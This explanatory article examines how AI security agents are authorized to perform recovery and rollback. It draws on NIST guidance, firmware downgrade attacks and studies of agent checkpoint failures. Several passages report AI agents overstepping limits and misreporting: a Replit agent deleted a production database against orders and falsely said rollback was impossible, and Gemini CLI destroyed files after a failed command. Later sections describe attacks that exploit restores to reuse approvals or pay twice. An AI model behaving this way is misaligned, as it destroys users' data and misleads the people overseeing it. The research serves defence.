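# Authorizing automated recovery and rollback by AI security systems

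## What automated recovery is and what it means to authorize it

Automated recovery is the use of software to restore a computer system after an attack or a fault, without a person carrying out each step. For a long time, this software consisted mostly of scripts, which took only the actions an administrator had chosen in advance for events such as a server not responding. Cloud providers and security companies have begun to give this work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can investigate a problem, choose a remedy and apply it. A security agent is an AI agent that detects or investigates security problems and can act on the systems it protects.

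A recovery action is any action that returns a system to working order, such as restoring a backup, rebuilding a server or switching to a spare. Many are rollbacks, which return all or part of a system to an earlier recorded state. Every recovery action changes something that people depend on, so somebody or something has to decide whether to allow it.

### From the alert to the restored system

Many organizations follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when they handle security incidents. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides incident handling into three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. Within these functions, getting from an alert to a working system takes roughly five steps.

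Automated recovery begins with detection. Monitoring software watches logins, network traffic, files and settings, filters a very large number of events down to a few, and raises an alert when some of them look like an incident. The next step is diagnosis, which means working out which machines the attacker or fault reached, in what order, and what the root cause was. Agents already do much of this work. *Autonomous incident response*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the AWS DevOps Agent compares each new alert with ongoing investigations, typically looking back over 20 minutes, and either attaches the alert to one of them or opens a new one. In one AWS example, the agent took four minutes to trace a burst of server errors to a recent code deployment that had overloaded a database. It then suggested either adding database capacity or rolling back, so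 the diagnosis did not settle which recovery action to take.

Containment stops the incident from spreading. Nelson and colleagues give the examples of quarantining malicious software and moving an infected computer to an isolated network. They place eradication next, when responders delete the malicious software, disable breached accounts and close the weaknesses that let the attacker in. During recovery, responders bring the system back by restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines, replacing damaged files, installing patches and changing passwords. They should check a backup for signs of compromise before they use it, and check the restored system again before they put it back into service. Recovery may start while the response is still going on.

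The distinction between containment and recovery matters most for what follows. Isolating a machine contains an attack without changing the machine's contents, so an administrator can reconnect it later. Recovery changes the machine itself. A mistaken isolation can be expensive, particularly if the machine serves customers, but a mistaken restore may also overwrite the only copy of some data. Speed figures for one therefore do not apply to the other. According to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026), the security company Blackpoint contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at the fastest. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only containment.

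Nelson and colleagues also treat recovery differently from containment and eradication. They suggest that organizations consider letting their security tools perform some containment and eradication actions automatically, but they make no similar suggestion for recovery. Instead, they advise organizations to tell everyone with recovery duties which authorizations each part of the plan requires.

### The main recovery actions

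Recovery actions differ in how much of a system they restore, and some restore nothing. The narrowest is the file restore, which replaces damaged files with clean copies. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to weigh speed, precision and reliability when choosing between restoring only the affected files and restoring all files. Restoring only the affected files preserves legitimate changes elsewhere on the machine, but it works only if the responders have found all the damage. Techzine's *Rubrik introduces AI agent and security layer for Claude Code* describes a commercial version for source code, in which the data-protection company Rubrik stores unalterable copies of repositories outside the development environment so that a team can restore a repository after an AI agent has deleted all its branches.

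A configuration revert restores earlier settings and changes nothing else. Rubrik's product also copies the instructions, tool permissions and configuration files of agents built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It monitors these for unauthorized changes and can automatically restore an earlier version. Its competitor Cohesity announced a similar product in September 2026 that can restore an agent's memory as well as its configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Cohesity adds recovery capabilities for AI agents and the data they manage* (2026). AI agents are thus used to carry out recovery and may also need it themselves.

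Larger restores depend on a checkpoint, a saved copy of some of a system's state that an administrator can restore. A snapshot is a checkpoint that captures a whole disk, server or database at one moment, and a full snapshot restore puts all of it back, including any parts the attack didn't touch. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a case in which a whole database was restored. An AI agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

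A software downgrade replaces a faulty release with the one before it. Microsoft has published a demonstration in which its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) does this on its own. A slow release goes into production and raises response times from about 50 milliseconds to about 1,500. An alert fires roughly four minutes later. The agent restores the old release within about four seconds of the alert, and the service is healthy again in about half a minute. Because Microsoft built the slow release for the demonstration, the timing measures how fast the agent can apply a known remedy but doesn't test how it would handle a fault that nobody had staged.

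Credential resets are recovery actions but not rollbacks, because the old password or key must never work again. NIST's earlier *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) describes an organization that restores its directory, the database that holds its user accounts, while the attacker still has access to an account that can manage it. The restore succeeds, but only issuing new credentials or removing the account would end the intrusion.

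Failover moves the work to a spare and leaves the broken component to be repaired later. Bartock and colleagues say a recovery plan may cover backup servers and alternate sites. A more recent document, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, applies failover to keeping AI agents themselves running. If an agent's language model becomes unavailable, a fallback chain sends its requests to another model. In AWS's example, Claude 3 Haiku takes over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS adds that users should be notified if the quality drops.

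Finally, restoring a checkpoint cannot undo some effects, such as Vanlightly's example of an email that the wrong person has already read. The only remedy is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect. For example, a shop that has charged a customer twice issues a refund, and both the charge and the refund stay in its records. Vanlightly describes the same pattern in data systems that only add records, where the operator retracts an error by publishing a corrected entry.

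### Scripts, playbooks and agents that choose

Before agents, organizations mostly prepared for incidents with playbooks. Bartock and colleagues define a playbook as a plan of the steps an organization can follow to recover, often tailored to one type of event. A script writes such steps as code that a computer can run. In both cases, people choose the actions before the incident.

An agent chooses its recovery action during the incident. In its SRE Agent documentation, Microsoft contrasts scripts, which take the same action whatever the circumstances, with an agent that uses its investigation, its record of past incidents and the customer's instructions. The agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another.

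This flexibility is the selling point, but it also limits what an organization can review in advance. An engineer can check the action a script will take, but with an agent can check only the range of actions open to it, which may be wide. Within its permissions, Microsoft's agent can run nearly any Azure command-line command, including those that assign access rights. The exceptions include deletions and all commands to Key Vault, the service that stores customers' passwords and encryption keys.

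The choice also depends on whether the agent has an accurate picture of the system. Vanlightly recounts a second incident, in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one after another. When the user asked it to reverse the move, the agent searched for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that agents may be poor at repairing their own mistakes, because the error that caused the damage also corrupts the attempt to undo it, and that recovery may need controls outside the agent. The two incidents show that an agent's report of what is recoverable, or of what it has just done, may be false, but they cannot establish how often this happens, especially with newer models.

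Cloud providers nevertheless now give agents recovery tasks. Microsoft's documentation describes an agent that diagnoses a problem, identifies a fix, checks its permissions, carries out or proposes the fix, and checks whether it worked. AWS says its DevOps Agent produces plans with specific actions to resolve an incident, confirm success and revert the changes if necessary. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) reports that the agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, with an operator's approval for each one. Takayama tried it on two staged network faults. The first repair failed because it required a new firewall rule, an operation that AWS did not yet support for the agent. In the second, the agent asked for approval and added a missing network route, which restored the application.

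Both products are general operations tools, and their demonstrations deal with faults rather than attacks. The security vendors describe recovery in less detail. Rubrik claims that its agent automates recovery procedures that people previously did mostly by hand, while Cohesity describes using agents across response and recovery as a vision.

### An invented example: the payment gateway

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer runs a payment gateway, a server that passes card payments from the shop to the banks. At 02:00 an automatic job takes a snapshot of the entire gateway. At 09:00 an administrator learns that a key to the gateway has leaked. She revokes the key in the gateway's access list, which is stored on the same server, and installs a security patch. At 14:00 the retailer's security agent finds a tampered file on the gateway and proposes to restore the 02:00 snapshot.

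The proposal has some merit, since a full restore would probably remove the tampered file and any other changes the attacker had made since the night before. But it would also undo the administrator's work from that morning. The agent could instead replace only the tampered file, or the retailer could isolate the gateway and fail over to a spare while somebody investigates.

Before restoring anything, the backup system needs to authenticate the request. Authentication checks that a request really comes from the actor it appears to come from, here the security agent's own account. It doesn't show whether the restore is a good idea. A genuine agent using a valid account may have misread the evidence, or an attacker may have planted evidence.

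Authorization is the decision that a given actor may take a given action on a given target now. Changing the actor, action, target or time can change the decision. The retailer might let the agent restore test servers but not the gateway, replace a file on the gateway but not the whole disk, or restore the disk at night but not during the trading day.

An approval is a person's authorization of one particular action, as when the engineer on duty reads a proposal to restore a server and agrees to it. A standing authorization is instead a rule, approved in advance, that lets a defined class of actions run without approval of each one. An agent acting under such a rule is still authorized, even though nobody has reviewed the individual case.

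Commercial systems make these distinctions. Microsoft says its SRE Agent has one layer that determines which identity can authenticate, another that determines what that identity can access, and further controls over what the agent may do and when. Microsoft also separates permission, the technical ability to reach a resource, from the setting that determines whether the agent must ask before it acts. The agent has to satisfy both. AWS lets an approval include the identifier of the paused operation that requested it, which links the person's answer only to that operation.

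Two older principles of access control apply to agents as they do to people. Least privilege means an actor receives only the permissions its task requires. Microsoft's agent, for instance, starts with read access, and an administrator must grant anything more. Separation of duties means no single actor controls every step of a sensitive action, so whoever proposes a restore cannot also approve it.

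Recovery plans written for human teams usually name the people who may activate them. Bartock and colleagues describe a typical plan as listing two or more managers who can do this, with their contact details. At the retailer, however, software proposes the recovery and has already chosen the target, the snapshot and the time, while a possibly compromised gateway continues to handle payments. This raises the question of who may approve the proposal, and on what terms.

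## Why a rollback needs the same checks as any other change

A rollback writes to the system as any other change does. Restoring the gateway to its 02:00 state would overwrite its entire disk, including all the files that nobody has tampered with. The retailer may be tempted to approve the restore without much thought because, as far as anyone knows, the gateway was working properly at 02:00, and going back to that state can look more like removing a change than making one.

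The rollback also restores an out-of-date state. The snapshot dates from 02:00, seven hours before the administrator learned of the leaked key. At 02:00 the retailer had no reason to reject the key. By 14:00 it has a very good reason, but the snapshot does not reflect that.

The table shows what the full restore would do, assuming that the gateway keeps its payment records and activity logs on the same disk.

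| On the gateway | At 02:00 | At 14:00 | After the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| File that the agent flagged | Probably clean | Tampered | Probably clean |
| Leaked key | Accepted | Revoked | Accepted |
| Security patch | Missing | Installed | Missing |
| Payment records since 02:00 | None yet | Complete | Lost |
| Logs of the attacker's activity since 02:00 | None yet | Present | Lost |

The agent proposed the restore to make the change in the first row, which would repair the damage. The changes in the next two rows are the most dangerous, because anyone who used the key to break in could use it again, this time on a server without the patch.

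The retailer would have to reconstruct its lost payment records from the banks' records, because the banks would still have processed those twelve hours of payments. Without the logs, responders would also find it harder to work out how the attacker got in and whether other machines are affected. Copying the disk before the restore would save the records and the evidence, but it wouldn't solve the problems with the key or the patch.

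All of this happens because a full restore reverts the administrator's changes along with the attacker's. Restoring more of the disk makes the agent more likely to remove everything the attacker did, but it also removes more legitimate work. Somebody has to weigh that loss against the benefit before the restore runs.

### Two conditions for a rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that keep information from one task to the next. It sets out several conditions that every change to this stored information should meet and argues that a rollback must itself meet two of them.

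One proposed condition, called authority monotonicity, is that a stored record may influence an action only while a current, unrevoked authority covers it. Authority may shrink over time but must never silently grow back, so a rollback must not revive authority that someone has withdrawn or that an earlier action has used up. Restoring a gateway fails this test if it makes a leaked key that was revoked work again. A restore also fails if it erases the record that an agent has used a one-time refund approval, because the agent may then use the approval again.

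The other condition is scope non-expansion. A change may preserve or narrow the set of users, tasks and tools a record applies to, but must never silently widen that set. For instance, an agent should not apply one user's preference when it acts for another user. Under this condition, a recovery action must not exceed its authorization. If the retailer has authorized the agent to repair one file, the agent may not restore the whole disk, even though that would also repair the file.

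Ding and colleagues wrote these conditions for the records an agent keeps, such as its memories, permissions and credentials, so applying them to a server's disk extends their original use. Authority monotonicity needs little adaptation, because the gateway's access list is itself a stored record of permissions. Scope non-expansion needs more interpretation, because Ding and colleagues use "scope" to mean where a record may apply, while here it means which parts of a system an action may alter.

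The word "silently" also matters, because recovery should sometimes give a person more access than they had just before the restore. If the attacker had deleted a legitimate administrator's account, for example, recovery should bring it back. The conditions allow this if someone entitled to grant the access decides to do so. They rule out only access that returns simply because it was in the backup.

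A backup rarely contains enough information to tell these cases apart. Ding and colleagues model a stored record as having eight fields, including its content, the authority behind it, its scope, its origin and the decisions it has influenced. They write that most agent memory systems explicitly represent only the content. A snapshot of the gateway has much the same limitation. It shows that the key was on the access list at 02:00, but not that the administrator revoked it at 09:00. The backup system has to get that information from somewhere else.

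Few studies of agents address rollback of any kind. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works, most of them from 2023 to mid-2026, and classified them by the operations on stored information they address. They counted 269 that address retrieval and only 27 that expose any rollback mechanism. The 27 cover three different operations: reverting an agent's own stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the low count is unlikely to result from a gap in their search.

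The exact number is less reliable. When two people independently classified a sample of 236 works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The collection covers research literature, including benchmarks and other surveys, so it doesn't measure how many commercial agents can roll back. The count also doesn't show how many of the 27 mechanisms check authority before they run. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The case for checking rollbacks therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other kinds of systems.

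### What firmware makers learned about old versions

Hardware makers have long dealt with a similar problem in firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware stays in a device's memory when the power is off, and that owners may rarely or never update it. Manufacturers sign their firmware so that a device can verify where it came from. But an old version with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the signature alone doesn't show that the device should run it. In a downgrade attack, also called a rollback attack, the attacker installs such a version and exploits the weakness.

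The usual defence is a version check. The device stores a minimum version number, which the manufacturer raises after repairing a serious weakness, and rejects anything older. *Asset*, a page from a security guide for the open-source firmware project EDK II, tells developers to authenticate each new image and check its version to prevent a rollback attack. The minimum version has to be stored where a rollback cannot change it, or restoring an old copy of the software would also restore the old, lower minimum. The gateway's access list has no such protection, because it is on the disk that the snapshot would overwrite.

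In 2024, the security researcher Alon Leviev showed that an attacker with administrator rights could make Windows replace current system files with outdated ones while the computer still reported that it was fully up to date. The attack, which he called Windows Downdate, made weaknesses that Microsoft had already repaired usable again. Microsoft has since released fixes for the vulnerabilities it acknowledged.

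Version checks are harder to apply to recovery, which often has to install an earlier copy on purpose. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) cover protecting firmware, detecting unauthorized changes, and recovering from attacks "rapidly and securely". According to a summary by the firmware company AMI, a computer counts as recoverable under the guidelines only if all its critical devices can detect corruption and have the means to recover from it.

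SP 800-193 deals separately with recovering code and recovering critical data, such as the settings a device needs to start correctly. For code, a manufacturer's signature can show that a recovery image is genuine. Settings differ between machines, so the manufacturer cannot sign them all in advance. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* explains that a computer and its hard disk controller may each need a separate chain of trust for recovering critical data. In a chain of trust, each component verifies the next, starting with one that an attacker should be unable to alter. TechTarget also notes that firmware updates require both authentication by the manufacturer and authorization from the owner, so a genuine update may still lack the owner's approval.

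*Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, from the chip maker Microchip, advises that only authorized personnel should be able to start a recovery. It also warns that the key used to sign a recovery image may since have been revoked. If the device refuses the image, it may be unable to recover, but if it accepts the image, it trusts a key that its owner has rejected. The manufacturer can avoid this by supplying a newly signed recovery image whenever it retires a key. Similarly, the retailer could have taken a new snapshot as soon as the administrator finished her work that morning. That snapshot would have included the patch and the revocation, but also any changes the attacker had already made.

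Firmware is only a partial precedent, however. A firmware image usually comes from one manufacturer and has one version number, so a device can compare two numbers and refuse the lower one. A server's disk contains thousands of items that different people changed for different reasons. After an attack, some should go back to their old state and others should not, so the retailer would need to compare the snapshot with the current gateway item by item, starting with its keys and patches.

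### How NIST's security controls treat a rollback

NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for US government systems, puts changes and recovery in separate families of controls. In the current release, 5.2.0, no control in either family states outright whether a rollback counts as a change.

FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* sets out the rules for changes. Under control CM-3, an organization reviews each proposed change of the types it has chosen to control, explicitly considers the effects on security and privacy before approving or rejecting it, and keeps a record. CM-4 requires the organization to analyze those effects before anyone makes the change. CM-5 requires it to define and enforce who may make changes. Stricter versions of these controls block a change until the designated approvals arrive, or require two people to authorize it.

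FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* sets separate rules for recovery. CP-10 calls for returning a system to "a known state" within a set time after a disruption, compromise or failure. The 02:00 snapshot is a known state, but not necessarily a safe one. A stricter version of CP-10 requires organizations to be able to restore from information that is under configuration control and protected against alteration. Such protection could show that nobody had modified the snapshot since 02:00, but not that the retailer had since revoked a key.

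CP-2 comes closer to the problem by requiring a recovery plan to address full restoration "without deterioration of the controls originally planned and implemented". Losing a security patch in a rollback looks like a deterioration. It is less clear whether losing a revocation from the same morning also counts, because the revocation may not have been among the controls the organization originally planned.

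The better reading is that a rollback falls under the change controls. NIST's explanation of CM-3, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, covers changes to baseline configurations and settings, the repair of vulnerabilities, and unscheduled changes. The gateway restore would be an unscheduled change that alters settings and undoes a vulnerability fix. An enhancement to CM-2 has organizations keep previous configurations "to support rollback", so NIST clearly considered rollbacks, but the text of CM-3 does not exempt them.

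FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) tells cloud providers to make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources wherever reasonable, instead of modifying live systems directly, and links this rule to both CM-3 and CM-5. Rolling back by redeploying last week's version uses the same mechanism as deploying a new version, so it would be odd to control only one of them.

Still, organizations can treat rollbacks more leniently. CM-3 lets each organization decide which types of change to control, so one could leave out restores. FedRAMP includes CP-10 in all three of the baseline classes listed, but CM-3 in only two. A provider in the remaining class must be able to recover its systems, and must analyze changes and restrict who makes them, but it doesn't have to follow CM-3's approval process.

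The contingency planning family has an optional control that requires two people to authorize deleting a backup, but none for restoring one, although the wrong restore can also destroy data. An organization that wants two people to approve restores would have to use the dual-authorization version of CM-5, which is in none of FedRAMP's baselines. FedRAMP's *Recovery Planning* (2026) links its rule on reviewing backups to CP-10 and the enhancement on keeping old configurations, but not to CM-3 or CM-5, so an engineer who consulted only that rule could miss the controls on approving changes.

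### Earlier approval and the cost of delay

Engineers can reasonably skip some functional tests when they go back to software that has run in production for weeks, because it is better understood than a new release. This partly supports the objection that a second approval adds nothing because the retailer has already approved the configuration in the snapshot.

But approving a change means approving a step from one state to another. When the retailer approved the configuration that was running at 02:00, its reviewers compared it with the configuration it replaced. Nobody considered the step from a patched gateway that rejects the leaked key to an unpatched one that accepts it. An impact analysis of that step would reveal problems that did not exist at the time of the earlier approval.

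The snapshot itself was probably also never approved by anyone. An automatic job took it unattended and would have copied any malicious files along with the legitimate ones. The earlier approval is therefore useful evidence that the configuration was once acceptable, but not proof that the snapshot is safe to restore now.

Delay is the more serious objection. While checks are running, the gateway may be losing sales with the attacker still active, and recovery that arrives too late may be of little use. NIST's own documents stress speed. CP-10 includes a time limit, and Regenscheid asks for recovery that is both rapid and secure. If every restore had to wait for a committee, engineers would probably start restoring systems without its approval.

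However, software can compare the keys in a snapshot with a current list of revoked keys within seconds, and can check installed patches the same way. The retailer could issue a standing authorization for the agent to restore the gateway whenever both comparisons succeed, so nobody would need to wake an engineer. SP 800-53 already allows for this kind of automation, since one version of CM-3 provides for automatic security responses when someone changes a baseline configuration without authorization.

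Under such a rule, the 02:00 snapshot would fail both comparisons. The agent could look for a better snapshot or, if the rule allowed it, restore this one on an isolated network. Software would then revoke the key again and reinstall the patch before the gateway returned to service. Meanwhile, the retailer could send payments through the spare. Even the about four seconds in Microsoft's staged demonstration might be enough time for a simple comparison.

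Advance approval doesn't remove all the delay, though. Somebody has to keep the list of revoked keys up to date and store it where the restore cannot overwrite it. Testing a restored server takes longer than comparing two lists. And some decisions depend on circumstances nobody anticipated when writing the rules, such as whether to give up twelve hours of payment records to be rid of an attacker sooner. The retailer may sometimes decide that staying offline longer is worse than the risk of reviving a key. That can be reasonable if the decision is made by someone who knows about the key and has the authority to accept the risk.

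### When an agent undoes its own change

The strongest case for a lighter check is an agent that reverses something it has just done. Suppose that at 14:20 an engineer lets the security agent block a range of suspicious network addresses at the gateway. Her approval also lets the agent remove the block within ten minutes if legitimate payments start to fail. Payments start to fail at 14:23, so the agent removes the block. It does not need to ask again, because she considered the removal along with the block three minutes earlier and her approval is still in force. AWS's DevOps Agent similarly includes the steps for reverting a repair in its repair plan.

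For decades, databases have grouped related writes into transactions. If a transaction fails partway, the database discards those writes and leaves other people's work alone. *CP-10 System Recovery and Reconstitution*, a copy of NIST's text for that control, lists transaction rollback among the ways to recover a database. Ding and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that applies the idea to AI agents. It groups several of an agent's tool calls into one transaction and tracks their effects so that the agent can cancel a half-finished task cleanly. The research system STRATUS also relies on agents undoing their own changes.

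Even so, the exception is narrow. If another engineer edits the same block at 14:22, restoring the old version would overwrite her work. If someone has since revoked a key in the old setting, the agent must leave that key out. The undo also cannot reverse effects outside the gateway, such as customers giving up when their payments failed.

The agent must also know what it changed, but its own account may be wrong, as it was in the Gemini CLI incident. The value to restore should therefore come from a log the system keeps, and the system should confirm that the current value is still the one the agent wrote.

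Reversing someone else's change is different, even when the commands are just as simple. Suppose the agent decided that the morning's patch was slowing down payments and proposed to remove it. The administrator had a reason for installing the patch, which may not be recorded on the gateway. The agent's permission to block network addresses does not extend to her patch, and separation of duties means that it cannot approve its own proposal. Someone who knows why she installed the patch, or can find out, has to decide. Restoring the 02:00 snapshot needs the same scrutiny on a larger scale, because it would reverse every change made to the gateway in twelve hours, including any the agent did not know about.

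## How restoring an old state can revive spent approvals and revoked access

Restoring the 02:00 snapshot would reset the gateway, but everything outside it, such as the banks' records and an attacker's copy of the leaked key, would stay as it was at 14:00.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recovery boundary" for the limit of what a restore puts back. A restore returns everything inside the boundary to its saved state and leaves everything outside unchanged. A permission can lie inside the boundary while the event that should have ended it, such as a leak or a completed payment, lies outside. The restore then brings back the permission as if that event had never happened.

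### What a checkpoint covers

AI agents also have checkpoints. An agent on a long task builds up a conversation history, intermediate results, edited files and approvals, and restarting from scratch after every crash would waste that work. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents and found three typical recovery boundaries.

LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the agent's conversation, progress and pending steps, but not the files it is working on. The general-purpose agent Hermes and the coding agent Cline save the project files. Hermes also rolls back the latest turn of the conversation, while Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, saves an environment's whole file system and memory, including running programs. That snapshot still leaves out anything another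 organization holds, such as a bank's ledger.

A security agent therefore has at least two boundaries, one for the system it protects and one for itself. If the retailer restores only the gateway, the agent may still assume that the morning's patch is installed. If the agent crashes and the retailer restores only the agent, the agent may have no record of what it just did to the gateway.

Wu and colleagues describe this with a simple model. An agent system has several components, such as a conversation, a folder of files or a running tool, and each of them changes over time. A checkpoint covers a set of components, K, and saves their states at a time c. Everything beyond the system, including banks, mailboxes and remote databases, is the outside world, W. If someone restores the checkpoint at a later time r, then in slightly simplified notation the agent resumes from

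R = ( K(c), O, W(r) )

Here K(c) stands for the saved states, O for the states of the components that the checkpoint left out, and W(r) for the outside world at the time of the restore. Those components may have kept their latest state or restarted from an even older one. For the gateway, K is the disk, c is 02:00 and r is 14:00.

R may be a state the system was never in, because it mixes the system's consistent state at time c with a different consistent state from just before time r. Even if a restore puts back every saved byte correctly, it can leave the system in a state that no uninterrupted run could have reached.

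Such a restore breaks what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity. This property means that, after a restore, the states, decisions, assumptions and effects that matter for security stay consistent with a history that could have happened without the restore. A restore can break it by creating an impossible state, such as a passed security check alongside a file that nobody has checked. It can also create a possible state that leads to an impossible next step. For example, an agent that has already made a payment may return to the moment just before it, with the approval unused again, and pay a second time. Execution continuity is a wider requirement than Ding and colleagues' two conditions for rollbacks because it also covers facts that grant no authority, such as a test result.

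### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues identify five failure modes, none of which requires anyone to tamper with a checkpoint.

**Missing internal state.** The checkpoint omits a component the agent depends on. Suppose an agent checks a deployment manifest, a file that lists what to install, and saves the result, but the manifest is in a temporary folder that the checkpoint doesn't cover. After a crash, the system recreates the folder from its original template, and the agent relies on the saved result and deploys a manifest it never checked.

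A checkpoint is inconsistent when it covers the right components but their saved states come from different moments. Suppose an agent patches a vulnerable file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. If the restore brings back the note from after the tests and the file from before the patch, the agent may submit the vulnerable file.

A saved state that was correct when the system saved it can become wrong because something outside the system has changed. For example, an agent may have a list of current employees who are allowed to receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company and a restore later brings back the old list, the agent can send documents to a former employee. The gateway's leaked key is a similar case.

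After a restore, an agent usually repeats the steps that followed the checkpoint, and it may get a different result. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a random selection of tests before it releases software. The tests reveal a defect, but the agent crashes before it records this. On the second run, a new selection misses the defect, and the agent releases the software. An attacker who can cause repeated restores gets another chance at a different result each time.

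A restore can erase an agent's record of something it did in the outside world. For instance, an agent asks a cloud service for a new credential and crashes before it records the credential's identifier. After the restore, it requests and receives a second credential. The first one still works, but nobody is tracking it. Spent approvals usually return in the same way, because the restore erases the agent's record of using the approval but doesn't undo the action the agent used it for.

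### How often the failures occurred

To measure these failures, Wu and colleagues took 347 task traces from two benchmarks, TerminalBench and AgentBench, which cover work such as software engineering, system configuration and database queries. They ran each task on five frameworks with DeepSeek-v4 as the language model, for a total of 1,735 executions, or 347 per framework. In each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own recovery function and looked for the five failures. The table combines the results from both benchmarks, and one execution could show several failures.

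| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 |
| Different behaviour on replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 |
| Forgotten external effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 |

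E2B's checkpoints had no missing or inconsistent internal state, because E2B saves a whole environment at one moment. But they did no better than some narrower checkpoints when the outside world changed. The retailer's snapshot of the entire gateway should likewise keep the files on disk consistent with one another, but it can't keep them consistent with the banks or with what the retailer has learned since.

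AI agents did most of the analysis, from reconstructing each execution to testing the suspected failures. Wu and colleagues then checked all the results by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real. The larger uncertainty is what counts as a failure. They treated a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. This definition is broad, and many of the 1,174 replay failures may be cases where the agent did the task differently the second time, so we can't conclude that two thirds of all restores are dangerous.

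The 40 forgotten effects probably understate the risk for a security agent. Few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on an outside service, whereas a security agent may block accounts, issue keys and send messages all day. An agent with a zero in the table may still be vulnerable. Cline had no failures from a changed outside world in the benchmark tasks, yet Wu and colleagues built a working attack on it using that kind of failure.

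They also picked 30 of the failures they had found and tried to build an attack on each, assuming that the agent had loaded a malicious set of instructions, and all 30 attacks worked. Wu and colleagues still describe the failures only as hazards, because whether an attacker can exploit one depends on the application around it. The study doesn't report any real breach.

None of the five frameworks is a security product, so applying the results to security agents is an inference. It is reasonable for products that save and restore their agents in a similar way, because the failures come from the recovery boundary rather than the type of task. But vendors may have added protections that the general frameworks lack, and the study can't show whether any have.

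### Valid decisions attached to the wrong thing

Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks in detail, on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph. In each, a person or system had made a genuine security decision, and restoring the old state applied that decision to the wrong thing.

In the Hermes case, an agent removed malicious code from a software repository, and the cleaned version correctly passed a security check. A restore then brought back the malicious version, but the agent kept the earlier check result, so it released the malicious code as verified.

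A Cline user had authorized a mail-forwarding rule for a test mailbox. A restore returned the agent to the point where it was about to create the rule, but by then the mail service had switched to the user's real mailbox. The agent created the rule there, and the service began forwarding real mail.

A user approved a LangGraph agent's payment of one invoice. The agent paid it, but a failure and a restore erased its record of the payment, so it paid the invoice again under the same approval.

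In all three attacks, the attacker had to be able to influence something the agent relied on, such as its instructions or an outside service, and to make a step fail at the right moment. The attacker did not need to forge an approval. In the Hermes and Cline attacks, the user started the restore with an ordinary command. Asking a person to approve each restore would therefore have helped only if that person also knew which of the agent's earlier decisions would survive it.

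The same mismatch can arise without a restore. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) points out that software may rebuild or replace an object after somebody has approved it, so checking the approval once is not enough. The approved object must either reach the point of use unchanged or be validated there.

Vague wording makes a mismatch more likely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their executions whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the engineer on duty at the retailer approves a restore of "the latest snapshot", her approval may cover a different snapshot an hour later. An approval that gives the identifier of the 02:00 snapshot would still cover only that snapshot.

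### Why a repeated request can look new

Banks and other online services have long had to handle duplicate payment requests. If the connection fails before the bank's response arrives, a shop's software can't determine whether its payment went through. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If the software sends the request again with the same key, the bank recognizes it and returns the original result without charging twice.

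This works only if the repeated request carries the same key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models often break this assumption. A conventional program can be written to send an identical request after a restart, but an agent that goes back to a checkpoint before the payment writes the request again and may invent a new key. The bank then finds no earlier request with that key and makes a second payment. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't solve this, because small rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change what it writes.

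Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the language model Qwen3-32B. They gave it a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicates. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of the 10 trials without a restore. The restore clearly caused the duplicates. The exact rate is less certain, since ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%, and a different model or framework might behave differently.

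A much larger study, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), tested agents that do remember their earlier requests. It covered 25,930 trials on nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, using simulated services in which requests timed out, arrived late or arrived twice. None of the trials involved restoring a checkpoint.

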